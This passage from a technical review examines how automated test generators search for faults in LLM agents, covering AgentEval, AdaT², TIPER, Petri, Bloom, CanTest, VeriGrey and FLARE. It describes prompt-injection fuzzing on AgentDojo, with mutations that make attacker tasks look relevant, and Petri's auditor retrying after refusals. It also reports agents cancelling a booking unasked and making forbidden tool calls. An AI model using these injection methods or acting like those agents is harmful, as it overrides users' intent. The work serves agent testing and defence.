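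The tests target boundaries, which are conditions that separate requests the agent must handle differently, such as whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. With at most 50 boundary tests per agent, AgentEval covered about 39 to 46 distinct boundaries on average. When the model wrote tests from the conversations without the graph, it covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer, depending on the agent.

To check the verdicts, Lin and colleagues used a second AI model as an auditor, with access to the agent's source code, database and tool calls. Over five repetitions on four agents, the auditor accepted 81 fail verdicts on boundary tests as real faults, but the researchers confirmed only 43 of these by hand. The reported false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% imply that the auditor had rejected roughly 35 other fail verdicts. By this rough calculation, a little over a third of the judge's fail verdicts on valid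 boundary tests were right, which is close to the worked example. The confirmed faults were serious. One airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next message.

The researchers also planted faults to see how many AgentEval would miss. They edited 89 recorded conversations to contain an error, and the judge caught about 74. They then changed a rule in the instructions of 32 copies of the agents, and AgentEval caught 28 on average. It caught only 17 of 29 faults planted in the agents' tools. Sometimes the agent worked out the right value despite the faulty tool, or noticed the problem and transferred the customer to a human. If a tool silently refunds the wrong amount, the conversation may contain no trace of the error.

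### AdaT² and a reward for passing

Much the same team later built AdaT², partly to address a weakness in AgentEval's tests. The graph does not record how the agent should behave, so the model writing each test has to supply the expected behaviour. AdaT² instead takes it from statements, which are sentences that each give one condition and what the agent must do when it holds, for example that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. Agents often explain a rule when they refuse a request, so a language model extracts the statements from the agent's replies in 24 exploratory conversations. A further check removes statements that the replies do not support. This method relies on the agent usually describing its policy correctly. If the agent consistently misstates a rule, the tests will treat the misstatement as the right answer.

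AdaT² writes a plain test from each of the highest-ranked statements. It then combines statements with transformation instructions from a list of 91, such as "omit one required input". In one case, it combined a statement about refunds after a cabin change with an instruction to approve only part of a proposed change. In the resulting test, the customer proposed moving two business-class flights to economy, approved the change for the first flight only, and asked whether that was possible. The correct answer is no, because of a cabin rule that the original statement did not mention.

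In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions gave 11,466 pairs, and the search could try at most 400. Many pairs make no sense, such as setting a number to zero in a request that contains no number. AdaT² therefore chooses the statement whose wording is least similar to those it has already used, and then picks the instruction with a bandit algorithm. Such algorithms are named after slot machines. They repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs, and have to balance options that have done well against options they have hardly tried. AdaT² adapts one called Bayes-UCB and gives each instruction k a score:

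f(k) = qᵢ(θₖ) × qᵢ(μₖ) × γ^mₖ

θₖ is the probability that the instruction yields a usable test, and μₖ is the average reward of the tests it yields. The search does not know either value, so it keeps a probability distribution for each and updates it after every attempt. qᵢ is a high but plausible value from that distribution. At attempt i it is the value that the true one falls below with probability 1 − 1/(i + 1), which is 90% at the ninth attempt and 99% at the ninety-ninth. An instruction with few attempts has a wide distribution and therefore a high qᵢ, so the search gives it a chance. The last factor discourages repetition: mₖ counts the earlier attempts with the instruction, and γ is 0.5. If one instruction has values of 0.9 and 0.95 but two earlier attempts, its score is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.21. An untried instruction with values of 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.48, and the search picks that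 one.

AdaT² gives full reward for a pass and none for a fail. It uses passing as a proxy for validity, which cannot be measured during the search. In the experiments, tests that passed were valid more often than tests that failed. Lin and colleagues admit that this reduces the reward for instructions that expose faults, but they assume faults are rare enough to keep the loss small. An instruction that exposes a fault in one test out of 50 loses only 2% of its possible reward. But one that exposed a fault in every second test would lose half, so the penalty is largest for the instructions a tester would most want to find.

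A human expert then reviewed the fail verdicts on valid tests and confirmed an agent fault in 12 of 15. For AgentEval's tests, the expert confirmed 6 of 18. The expert was one of the authors and had already seen the verdicts and the auditor's labels. The figure of 12 out of 15 also leaves out invalid tests, which a tester without an auditor would have to identify first. The comparison used a new version of AgentEval without its limit on the number of tests:

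| Domain (AdaT² / AgentEval) | Tests | Valid tests fully backed by the agent's own rules | Boundaries covered | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 300 / 90 | 83% / 56% | 75 / 71 | 1 / 3 |
| Banking | 300 / 91 | 82% / 68% | 147 / 82 | 1 / 1 |
| Retail | 276 / 83 | 77% / 66% | 71 / 70 | 9 / 1 |
| Telecom | 300 / 86 | 63% / 48% | 77 / 64 | 1 / 1 |

AdaT²'s tests were better supported by the agent's rules, and its fail verdicts were more trustworthy. It found 12 faults in 1,176 tests (about 1%), while AgentEval found 6 in 350 (about 1.7%), but these counts are too small to show which finds more faults per test.

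AdaT² did better at detecting planted faults. The researchers made eight copies of the airline agent and eight of the retail agent, and changed one passage of the policy in each copy. A test detected a fault if it passed on the original agent and failed on the altered one. AdaT²'s tests detected all eight airline faults and four of the retail faults. AgentEval's tests detected five and two, but there were fewer than a third as many of them. A reward for passing suits this kind of detection well, because a test that already fails on the original agent cannot show that a later change broke something.

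The experiments give little evidence that AdaT² gained much by learning from outcomes. It needed 52 attempts on average to write 50 transformed tests for the airline agent, while picking pairs at random took about 75. But a version that never updated its initial estimates needed only about 55, so most of the saving came from those estimates. For the retail agent, the version without updates needed about 52 attempts and AdaT² about 53. Learning may have improved the tests themselves, since 92% of AdaT²'s airline tests were valid, compared with 84% without updates. However, each figure is an average of only three runs.

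The same experiments cannot show which way of choosing pairs finds the most faults. In a set of 50 transformed tests, AdaT² averaged 0.3 valid tests with a fail verdict for the airline agent and 0.5 for the retail agent. Exp3, a bandit algorithm that spread its attempts more evenly, averaged slightly more than one for each agent, a difference of a few tests in total. The comparison also did not include a version of AdaT² that rewarded fail verdicts, so how many faults AdaT² misses by rewarding passes remains unknown.

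## Using past failures to choose and change tests

A failure can guide a search only if the search can produce related tests from it. The format in which the tester stores tests determines which parts of a test a mutation can change, and therefore which tests count as related.

### Three ways to represent a test

The simplest test format is free text that a language model rewrites. CanTest, Chen and colleagues' method for testing navigation agents, stores each test as a written instruction. To mutate a test, the search picks a new object or room from a list of those in the house, and a language model edits the instruction to match, changing as little else as possible.

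Free text can describe almost any situation, but a small edit can change the correct answer. Suppose a model rewrites an airline customer's story so that the booking is 20 hours old instead of 30. The agent should now cancel the ticket, and a test that still requires a refusal will report a false failure. CanTest largely avoids this problem because the program that judges the run uses the new destination.

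A list of features gives the tester more control. Sorokin and colleagues store each request to their in-car navigation assistant as a list of 13 features, such as the type of venue and the minimum rating. They developed this format for an earlier version of their tool, *STELLAR* (2026). Each feature becomes a number. If the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, they become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the search can change a rating slightly. Venue types have no natural order, so their numbers are only labels.

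The search changes each feature with a probability of 7%, or about one feature per mutation. It can also combine two tests, for example by swapping the cuisines of an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5. Rules then remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop, and a language model turns the features into a request of at most 12 words.

The features also record what the speaker asked for, so the oracle can compare them with the venue the assistant recommends. However, the language model does not always write a suitable request. Two experts reviewed 50 sample requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. The search is also limited to the listed features, although these 13 features allow 11.7 million combinations. If the tester of an airline agent did not list "partly flown trip" as a feature, a mutation could produce such a trip only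 by accident.

A structured scenario stores the parts of a test separately, including a persona that describes how the customer behaves, so the search can change one part and keep the rest. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents TIPER, a method that changes only the persona. A persona might have the simulated customer make one request at a time or give very little information. Personas contain no particular bookings or dates, so each one works with every task in the same domain.

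In each round, TIPER runs a persona on a few tasks. A language model reads the transcripts, looks for customer behaviour that seems to expose a weakness in the agent, and rewrites the persona to show more of that behaviour. If the agent scores lower with the new persona, TIPER tries that persona on a second set of tasks and checks whether the simulated customer kept to the assigned goal and facts.

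This check covers only failing runs. A customer who follows the script in most runs could still cause many of the failures.

TIPER drops a persona if another one lowers the agent's score at least as much on every task and more on at least one. A persona that causes trouble on only a few tasks can survive if no other persona lowers the score as much on those tasks. At the end, TIPER picks the persona that gives the agent the lowest average score and tests it on tasks that the search never used.

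The chosen personas lowered the average score in all 12 groups of tasks, by 6 to 34 percentage points, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the agent. In telecom customer service, the score fell from 81.5% to 56.2%. People checked 150 failures that TIPER had accepted as valid. They agreed that the test was valid in 148 cases and found a clear agent error in 143.

Xie and colleagues also tried four fixed personas from earlier work, including an emotional customer and one who goes off on tangents. The most effective of these lowered the telecom score by 14 points, compared with 25 for TIPER's persona, so adapting personas to a particular agent seems to help. But the ablation removed only TIPER's validity checks, so it does not show how much reading transcripts helps the search beyond trying many personas and keeping the one that lowers the score most.

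### Petri and Bloom

Two widely used tools for testing AI models, Petri and Bloom, also start from "seeds", but neither uses the results of one test to write the next. In Petri, a seed is a short set of instructions for the auditor, a language model that runs the test. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit whose *Inspect Petri* describes more than 170 built-in seeds.

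One of these seeds has the auditor play a user who is entering a manic episode, to test whether the target model will support the user's destructive plans. The auditor invents the details, writes the target model's system prompt, and makes up the results of any tools the model calls. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives an example in which the user wants to empty their savings that night and drive to Nevada. If the model urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. Only the auditor retains the abandoned attempt in its context.

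Within a single test, the auditor does a small search guided by results, using a refusal to decide what to try next. But a judge scores the transcript only after the conversation ends, and the scores do not affect later tests.

Letting the auditor return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again also changes what the scores mean. If a model misbehaves in 10% of attempts and the auditor makes five independent attempts in each test, about 41% of tests will contain some misbehaviour. That figure would greatly overstate how often one ordinary conversation goes wrong.

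*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring how often a model shows one particular behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. The seed is a configuration file that describes the behaviour and may include example transcripts. A language model analyses the description and writes many scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt. The tool runs each scenario, and a judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of runs that score at least 7. Because the scenarios do not depend on earlier scores, this share estimates how often such scores occur across the mix of scenarios that the configuration produces.

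The current version of Bloom runs on Petri's software, and its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, describes the same one-way process. Bloom can vary a scenario, for instance by changing the user's name or adding emotional pressure, but only before any test has run. People can edit the scenarios or delete unrealistic ones, but no step returns the scores to the model that writes the scenarios. Meridian Labs' list of changes to Petri, up to version 3.0.9, does not include such a step either. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the library, but as part of a new release.

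A tester could add feedback manually by putting transcripts of failures among the examples that Bloom reads before it writes scenarios. An experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that this could make the tests more productive but also move them towards forms that the tester already knows. The researchers measured how often models favour themselves when they are supposed to judge neutrally. Adding one example transcript raised the measured rate, and further similar examples added little. Without examples, the model that wrote the scenarios tended to use a different format, which was also valid but drew out the behaviour less reliably.

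### How often a mutation behaves like its parent

Mutating a failed test is worthwhile only if the new test is more likely to fail than a random one. This depends on locality, which is how often a mutated test behaves like its parent. Locality can be measured by the share of a failed test's mutations that also fail. This share should be compared with how often the parent fails when rerun, because a test with an intermittent fault will not fail every time and its mutations cannot be expected to either. It should also be compared with the failure rate of random tests. If the agent fails a third of all tests, about a third of the mutations will fail even if they have nothing in common with their parents.

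One way to allow for both is

locality = (m − b) / (r − b)

where m is the failure rate of the mutations, r is the failure rate of the parents when the tester runs them again, and b is the failure rate of new random tests. If the parents fail again 60% of the time, the mutations fail 40% of the time and random tests fail 10% of the time, locality is (40 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.6. A value of 0 means that mutating a failed test is no better than writing a random one, and a value above 1 means that the mutations trigger failures more reliably than their parents do. With 20 parents, ten repeats of each and ten mutations of each, the measurement takes 400 runs, plus the random tests.

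The tester should calculate this separately for each kind of mutation, since a change of wording may preserve a failure that a change of task removes. It also helps to count only mutations that fail in the same way as the parent, because otherwise a mutation that exposes a new, unrelated fault counts as similar behaviour. A high value can also come from a judge that repeats its mistakes.

Bloom provides some evidence on how much behaviour varies between similar tests. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. They also compared five slightly different variants of each of ten scenarios. In both cases, the scores varied little when their average was very low or very high, and much more when it was in the middle. When the average is near the middle, a failure may therefore disappear in a mutated test by chance.

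Part of this pattern comes from the scoring scale. When scores run from 1 to 10, a group with an average of 1.5 cannot have a standard deviation above about 2.1, while a group with an average of 5.5 can reach 4.5. The results also do not show how much of the difference in scores among variants came from the changes, because scores for identical scenarios also varied.

Behaviour can also change a great deal when a test's text stays the same. TIPER's personas lowered GPT-5.4's telecom score by 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 also played the customer, but by only 4.3 and 4.9 points when two other models played the customer from the same personas. In delivery tasks, the score fell by 25.0 points with GPT-5.4 as the customer and by 12.5 and 5.8 with the other two. Xie and colleagues suggest the models may act out the same instructions differently. A failure that depends on how one model plays a role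 may be weak evidence about real customers.

The same personas transferred well to new tasks, since all of the reported falls were measured on tasks that the search had not used. Removing the check on the customer's behaviour reduced the fall on telecom tasks from 25.3 points to 10.5. This is surprising, because a search without the check has more ways to make the agent fail. Xie and colleagues attribute the smaller fall to the search finding tricks that work only on particular tasks.

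### How CanTest scores a failure

CanTest combines all these steps. It identifies which of the agent's abilities caused a failure, turns the result into a score, and uses the score to choose seeds and decide how much to change them.

At each step of a run, CanTest compares the output of each capability (perception, memory, planning and decision) with an expected output. An image-labelling model lists the objects the agent should have seen, and a record of earlier views supplies what it should remember. A pathfinding program with the full map supplies a good route. For decisions, the expected action is the one in the agent's own plan.

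An agent can make several errors and still complete its task, so CanTest checks which errors caused a failure. It goes back to the step where an error occurred, replaces the agent's output with the expected one, and lets the run continue. If the agent now succeeds, CanTest treats that error as a cause of the failure. If correcting any one of several errors would have made the run succeed, it attributes the failure to the earliest of them.

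In one case, an agent had to find a mirror but stood in front of it, did not recognise it and walked away. If the agent completes the task after CanTest supplies the correct label, the failure counts as a perception failure.

This method can wrongly attribute a failure to a capability. A program with the full map may find a better route than any the agent could have planned from what it had seen, so a successful correction may only show that the agent lacked information. When Chen and colleagues repaired the failures by replacing the faulty outputs, the agents succeeded in 81% to 97% of cases. The remaining failures are unexplained. By the definition of a cause, every repair should have worked, unless the agent behaves differently when it repeats a run or the repairs differed from the original corrections.

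The score of a failed test is

F = f + λ × e

Here f is 1 for a failure, and e is the size of the error that caused it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight λ lowers the score if the search already knows many failures of the same capability:

λ = average number of known failures per capability / number of known failures of this capability

Suppose the search has found 40 perception failures, 10 memory failures, 20 planning failures and 10 decision failures. The average is 20, so the weights are 20/40 = 0.5 for perception, 2 for memory, 1 for planning and 2 for decision. A perception failure with an error of 0.8 scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4. A memory failure with an error of 0.6 scores 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, even though its error is smaller. A test that the agent passes scores 0.

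CanTest selects each seed with a probability equal to its score divided by the total of all the scores. It then chooses between two kinds of mutation. A mild mutation keeps the destination room and changes the object in it, for instance from the sofa to the bookcase. An aggressive mutation changes the room as well. The probability of a mild mutation is

(F − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

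If the corpus contains just these three seeds, the results are:

| Seed | Score | Chance of selection | Chance of a mild mutation if selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception failure | 1.4 | 39% | 64% |
| Memory failure | 2.2 | 61% | 100% |
| Pass | 0 | 0% | 0% |

About 86% of all mutations would be mild. Aggressive mutations are meant for seeds that seem unlikely to fail, but CanTest never selects the least promising seeds, because they score 0. The passing test still affects how other seeds are mutated, because it sets the lowest score in the corpus. Without it, the perception failure would have the lowest score, and all its mutations would be aggressive.

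The paper is inconsistent about the value of f. The main text defines it as 0 for a failure and 1 for a success, but the algorithm in the appendix gives every passing test a total score of 0. The calculations above follow the appendix for passes and set f to 1 for failures, which fits the stated aim of finding tests that are more likely to fail. Under the main text's definition, the three seeds would score 0.4, 1.2 and 1, and the passing test would get 38% of the selections.

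The weight has its strongest effect when a capability fails for the first time. Suppose the search has found 40 perception, 20 planning and 10 decision failures, and then finds its first memory failure, again with an error of 0.6. The average is 17.75 failures per capability, so the weight is also 17.75 and the score is 11.65. If the corpus contains 70 other seeds with an average score of 1.5, this seed gets 10% of all selections, about seven times an equal share. As written, the algorithm calculates the score only once, so the seed would keep this advantage even after the search had found many more memory failures.

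### Searching before the first failure

Because a pass scores 0, CanTest never mutates a test that the agent passed, even if the agent behaved in a new way. Before the first failure, every seed scores 0, so the score can't guide the search and the selection formula divides zero by zero. Chen and colleagues do not say what CanTest does in this case. It could pick seeds at random or write new ones, but neither would use information from the earlier runs.

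This hardly mattered in the experiments, because even random testing found more than 70 failures for each agent. If an agent failed only one random test in 1,000, the search would need about 1,000 tests on average to find its first failure. AdaT² would not have this problem because it rewards passes, although it does so to produce valid tests.

A graded score can give the search some direction earlier. When Sorokin and colleagues test whether a model gives unsafe answers, a judge scores each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), because they consider a pass-or-fail verdict insufficient to guide the search. They use pass-or-fail verdicts only afterwards, to count failures. For the navigation assistant, a test fails if either the reply's wording or the venue's match to the request scores below 0.75. A test that scores 0.8 passes, but the search still ranks it above one that scores 1 when choosing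 parents, other things being equal.

The benefit can be large if the score falls as the agent gets closer to failing. Suppose an airline agent fails whenever a trip is partly flown and the customer has already raised another matter, and only then. If each condition independently occurs in 1 of 100 random tests, random testing needs 10,000 tests on average to produce both. If the score drops slightly when either condition is present, the search needs about 50 tests to find one of them. If each mutation then keeps that condition and has a 1 in 100 chance of adding the other, the search needs about 100 more tests to produce both.

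But an agent may handle each of two conditions perfectly and fail only when they occur together. Its score then stays at 1 until the first failure, so the graded scale is no more useful than pass or fail. A judge's scores may also vary slightly for reasons unrelated to how close the agent came to failing.

### What CanTest found

Besides random generation, Chen and colleagues compared CanTest with BehAVExplor, which uses the variety of the agent's behaviour as guidance, and VLATest, which they adapted from the testing of robots that handle objects. The table adds up the failures across the four capabilities:

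| Method | ApexNav | MGDM | Mem2Ego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 81 | 77 | 71 |
| BehAVExplor | 166 | 167 | 129 |
| VLATest | 203 | 198 | 175 |
| CanTest | 251 | 245 | 234 |

CanTest found more than three times as many failures as random generation. It is unclear how much of its 23% to 34% lead over VLATest comes from feedback, because the two methods also change different parts of a test. VLATest can alter the lighting, the camera angle and distracting objects, while CanTest rewrites the destination.

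The ablation is more informative because it compares versions of the same method. The full version found more failures than versions without the failure term f, without the capability term λ × e, or without any feedback. Removing either term alone had about the same effect. But the version without f still uses failures to guide the search, because the appendix's algorithm gives passing tests no capability term, so they still score 0. So only the comparison with the no-feedback version tests whether using past failures helps at all.

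It is less clear that the weight λ makes the search more balanced. On ApexNav, each capability accounted for between 21% and 29% of CanTest's failures. VLATest has no such weight, but its shares were slightly more even, from 22% to 27%. On Mem2Ego, CanTest's shares were more even, from 18% to 28% compared with 15% to 33% for VLATest. The ablation did not include a version that kept the capability term but fixed the weight at 1. That version would have measured the weight's effect directly.

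Chen and colleagues also checked whether CanTest was finding the same few failures repeatedly. They divided failures into eight types, such as failing to notice a visible object, mistaking one object for another, and taking a long detour. They then hand-sorted a random sample of 100 failures that CanTest found on ApexNav and another 100 that the best alternative found. CanTest's sample contained all eight types, while the other had no cases in which the agent confused the order of past landmarks or walked in loops.

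Comparing equal samples tests variety more fairly than counting all failures, but the difference of two types is weak evidence. A type that makes up 2% of a method's failures has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a type that makes up 1% has a 37% chance. Chen and colleagues report which types appeared but not how many failures belonged to each, so 90 of CanTest's 100 failures could be of one type. They also do not report whether the people who sorted the failures knew which method had found each one.

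The audit covered only one agent. It also left out random generation, so whether CanTest's failures are more varied than random ones remains untested. When Sorokin and colleagues compared samples of equal size, random generation produced more variety than failure-guided search.

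## Recording an agent's behaviour in place of code coverage

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a passing test if it makes the program run new code. This rule works poorly for agents, because an agent can do something new without running any new code. When a customer writes to an airline's AI agent, a short loop sends the conversation to the model, reads the reply and calls whichever tool the model chose. The loop takes the same branches whether the model cancels a ticket that the airline's policy allows it to cancel or one that the policy forbids it to cancel. Measuring code coverage inside the model doesn't help either, since the model performs much the same arithmetic on every input.

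In *FLARE*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four testing tools on an application in which several agents do research together. Every tool covered 100% of the application's statements and branches, but the application still had five failures that were not crashes: two were in agents' tasks, two involved tool use, and one was a run that did not end properly.

Code coverage remains useful for testing the harness, the ordinary code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines ten popular open-source agents and identifies the parts of each harness that depend on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and looks up the requested tool. On average, the developers' own tests exercised only 41% of the branches in those parts. Xiong and colleagues then generated tests for this code and found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.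 Such tests can show that the harness mishandles a badly formatted tool call, but not that the model chose the wrong tool.

To guide a search through the model's choices, a tester needs a record of what the agent did. There is no standard way to make one, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists coverage of an agent's steps among the open problems in testing. Researchers have measured which artificial neurons a test activates in small networks, but *RACC* (2026) explains that this becomes impractical for large language models.

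### Sequences of tool calls

Zhang and colleagues built VeriGrey to search for hidden instructions that an agent will obey. It logs the agent's tool calls and keeps a test as a seed if the sequence of calls is new. But if the hidden instruction worked, VeriGrey saves the test as a finding and does not mutate it, much as AFL treats crashes.

A seed's energy depends on what was new. VeriGrey gives it one mutation for a new sequence, another if the sequence contains a new transition from one tool to the next, and a third if it contains a new tool. Suppose an airline agent has so far produced only two sequences:

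- find customer → find reservation → cancel
- find customer → find reservation → search flights → change flight

The table compares four further runs with these two sequences.

| Sequence in the new run | What is new | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| find customer → find reservation → cancel | Nothing | Not kept |
| find customer → find reservation → search flights | Sequence | 1 |
| find customer → find reservation → search flights → cancel | Sequence and transition | 2 |
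| find customer → find reservation → transfer to a human | Sequence, transition and tool | 3 |

Many failures don't change the sequence of tools an agent calls. An agent that cancels a protected ticket can make the same three calls as one that cancels an eligible ticket. If an agent tells a customer something false without calling a tool, the sequence does not show the error. Tool sequences suit VeriGrey's purpose better, because the attacker usually wants the agent to take an action that requires a tool call, such as sending a message.

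### How much the feedback helped

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. The agent works on a task for its user, while an email, web page or similar source contains hidden instructions to do something else. A hand-written check determines whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. The researchers ran a separate search for each of the 97 user tasks, with at most 100 runs to try to trigger about nine attacker tasks.

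With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, VeriGrey triggered 70.7% of the attacker's tasks at least once, compared with 37.7% for a baseline that ignored the tool calls. VeriGrey also had a special mutation, which makes the attacker's task look relevant to the user's own task. The researchers therefore ran one version without the feedback and another without the special mutation:

| Attacker's tasks | Baseline (neither) | Feedback only | Special mutation only | Both |
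|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55.2% | 60.2% | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Medium | 7.6% | 10.1% | 20.2% | 30.1% |
| Hard | 11.3% | 13.4% | 21.6% | 43.3% |
| All | 37.7% | 44.0% | 59.6% | 70.7% |

Feedback accounts for only part of the gain. It added 6 percentage points without the special mutation and 11 with it. The special mutation added 22 points without feedback and 27 with it. These comparisons are approximate because the baseline is a separate program and may differ from VeriGrey in other ways.

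Feedback mattered most on the hard tasks, where it doubled the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%, but only in combination with the special mutation. This is probably because hard tasks often take many steps, so the search can benefit from keeping tests in which the agent completed some of them, just as the fuzzer in the four-byte example keeps "best" on its way to "bad!". Without the special mutation, the agent may refuse the attacker's task at once, which leaves no partial progress to keep. In a separate test, Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, twice tried to follow a hidden instruction and failed, using a different command each time. A later attempt succeeded.

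VeriGrey uses the tool calls to choose seeds and set their energy, and it also shows them to the language model that writes the next mutation. The experiment does not show which use helped, because the version without feedback used the tool calls for neither. The language model might write better tests after reading what went wrong, even if the search picked its seeds at random. The researchers also ran these comparisons with only one model. With two other models, VeriGrey's total lead over the baseline was 11 and 14 points, compared with 33 points with GPT-4.1.

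### How much detail to record

The search has to decide which differences between runs count as new behaviour. Suppose the airline agent has 12 tools and makes five calls in a run:

| What the search records | Number of possibilities | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool called | 12 | The order of the calls |
| Each pair of consecutive calls | 12 × 12 = 144 | Patterns that span three or more calls |
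| All five calls, ignoring order | 4,368 | Whether the agent checked the reservation before or after cancelling it |
| All five calls in order | 12⁵ = 248,832 | The arguments of the calls and the agent's messages |

A record that is too coarse soon stops guiding the search. Each run of five calls contains four pairs, and many of the 144 pairs would never occur in a sensible conversation. After perhaps a few hundred runs, the search will have recorded nearly all the pairs that the agent ordinarily produces. It will then discard almost every new test that passes, even if the agent has combined familiar steps in a new way.

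A record that is too fine can instead make nearly every run count as new. The search then keeps nearly every test, and being new no longer distinguishes a promising seed from any other. VeriGrey without feedback also kept every test. Sequences of seven calls have almost 36 million possibilities, and at the speed of Sorokin and colleagues' tests, a search would need about 23 days to run even 248,832 tests.

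AFL avoids this problem by recording edges and rough counts instead of the complete order of a program's steps. VeriGrey's energy rule is another compromise, because it can still reward new transitions once the search has seen all the tools, and new sequences after that. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes separate coverage scores for tools, decision paths and states, which would let a tester notice when one score has stopped rising while another has not.

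The arguments of a call, such as a reservation number or flight date, make it harder to choose what to record. VeriGrey logs them, which is essential for some agents. For example, Gemini CLI has a tool that runs commands, and the tool's name is the same whether the command lists files or deletes them. For an airline agent, however, two cancellations that differ only in the reservation number would count as different behaviour. If an argument contains free text, almost every call will count as new behaviour.

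One solution is to group arguments into a few categories, as AFL groups counts into ranges. For example, the search could record whether a reservation is unflown, partly flown or completely flown, and ignore the reservation number. If every tool had three such categories, there would be 36 kinds of call and 1,296 possible pairs. The search could then keep a passing test because it was the first to involve a partly flown trip. But somebody has to choose the categories, and a search that groups reservations by cabin class instead would not record that a trip is partly flown.

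### New sequences that appear by chance

Repeated runs of the same test can also produce different sequences. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents with four models ten times on each of 200 factual questions. The agents had only three tools, but ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences, depending on the model.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences in ten runs on tasks such as scheduling meetings. The tools always gave the same result for the same input, so the differences came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of the tools and 0.69 for their arguments. A search that records exact arguments will therefore count more random variation as new behaviour than one that records only the order of the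 tools.

Suppose a test produces its usual sequence in 80% of runs and each of four other sequences in 5%. Ten runs will then average about 2.6 different sequences, which is within the range both researchers found. If the search has seen only the usual sequence, a mutation that has no effect on the agent still has a 20% chance of producing a new sequence. The search would store the mutated test and give it energy, although repeating the original test could have produced the same new sequence.

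Yagubyan found that agents behaved less consistently when requests were ambiguous, so a search that rewards new sequences will tend to collect vague requests. That may be useful, since agents often fail on tests where their behaviour varies. In Mehta's experiment, agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions that produced at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time on those that produced four or more. Much of this gap probably exists because harder questions cause both more variation and more errors.

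However, on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, the agent produced at most two sequences and its most common answer was wrong. A search guided by new sequences is unlikely to return to such a question, even though the agent repeats the error unusually consistently.

Ordinary fuzzers run each new seed several times to collect statistics such as its average running time, as *MUZZ* (2020) describes. Testers of agents could repeat the tests that seem to show new behaviour. If a mutation really changed what the agent does, and the new sequence now appears in 80% of runs, that sequence has a 90% chance of appearing at least twice in three more runs. For a sequence that appears in 5% of runs, the chance is less than 1%. But repeating tests leaves fewer runs for new ones. If half of all tests look new and the search repeats each one three times, 1,000 runs cover only 400 different tests.

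A search should keep sequences even if they do not appear again. In ordinary software, an edge that appears in only some runs is usually a nuisance, but an agent that cancels a ticket before checking the reservation in one run out of 20 may have a serious fault. The search can save that run for the oracle without concluding that the latest mutation caused the behaviour.

### Checklists made before the search

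A tester can avoid some of these problems by listing in advance the behaviours that matter. The search then tracks how many of them the tests have exercised, and the tester can see which ones remain. A log of past sequences cannot show what remains, because nobody knows how many of the 248,832 possible sequences the agent would ever produce.

In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) build such a checklist from the declared structure of a multi-agent system. One of their examples is an airline service in which one agent directs customers to two others, one that answers questions and one that changes seats. The checklist has 13 items: the three agents, two permitted uses of tools, four forbidden uses and four possible handovers between agents.

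If the question-answering agent never makes a forbidden tool call, such as one to change a seat, this may only mean that no customer asked it to. A test therefore covers a forbidden use only if the log contains explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked attempt. Across ten systems, the generated tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted uses, and in 23 of 248 forbidden cases the agent made the forbidden call. Covering the whole checklist would show that the tests had tried every declared connection, but not that the agents had handled the customers' requests correctly.

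*Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes a checklist of written rules, each with a condition and an expected behaviour. A language model reads the record of a run and decides whether the condition arose. The researchers first compare the model's decisions with those of people. For the airline agent, a test would cover the rule about partly flown trips only if the customer had such a trip. This separates cancellations that look identical in a list of tool calls. But one such test covers the rule, so the checklist would not then steer the search towards combining a partly flown trip with an earlier unrelated request.

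### FLARE and the source code of multi-agent systems

FLARE, the tool that Hui and colleagues built, uses a language model to write the checklist from a multi-agent system's source code. The model reads the agents' instructions, their tools and the rules for taking turns, then lists the tasks each agent should perform and the orders in which the agents may act. For example, one application makes short videos with four agents. The script writer must go first and the director last, but if the agents can choose their own order, the voice actor and the graphic designer can go in either order, so there are two valid sequences.

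FLARE adds three kinds of misbehaviour to each agent's checklist: repeatedly producing no output, continuing after the work is finished, and straying from the assigned task. After a run, a language model matches the log to the checklist. FLARE then becomes more likely to choose the same seed and kind of mutation again if the run covered something new, and less likely if it didn't.

These mutations change the model behind an agent, the randomness of the model's output, or the order in which the agents start. They keep the user's request the same, because a different request might require different behaviour from the agents. FLARE therefore explores different system settings more than different user situations, and some of the failures it finds may not occur with the settings the developer chose.

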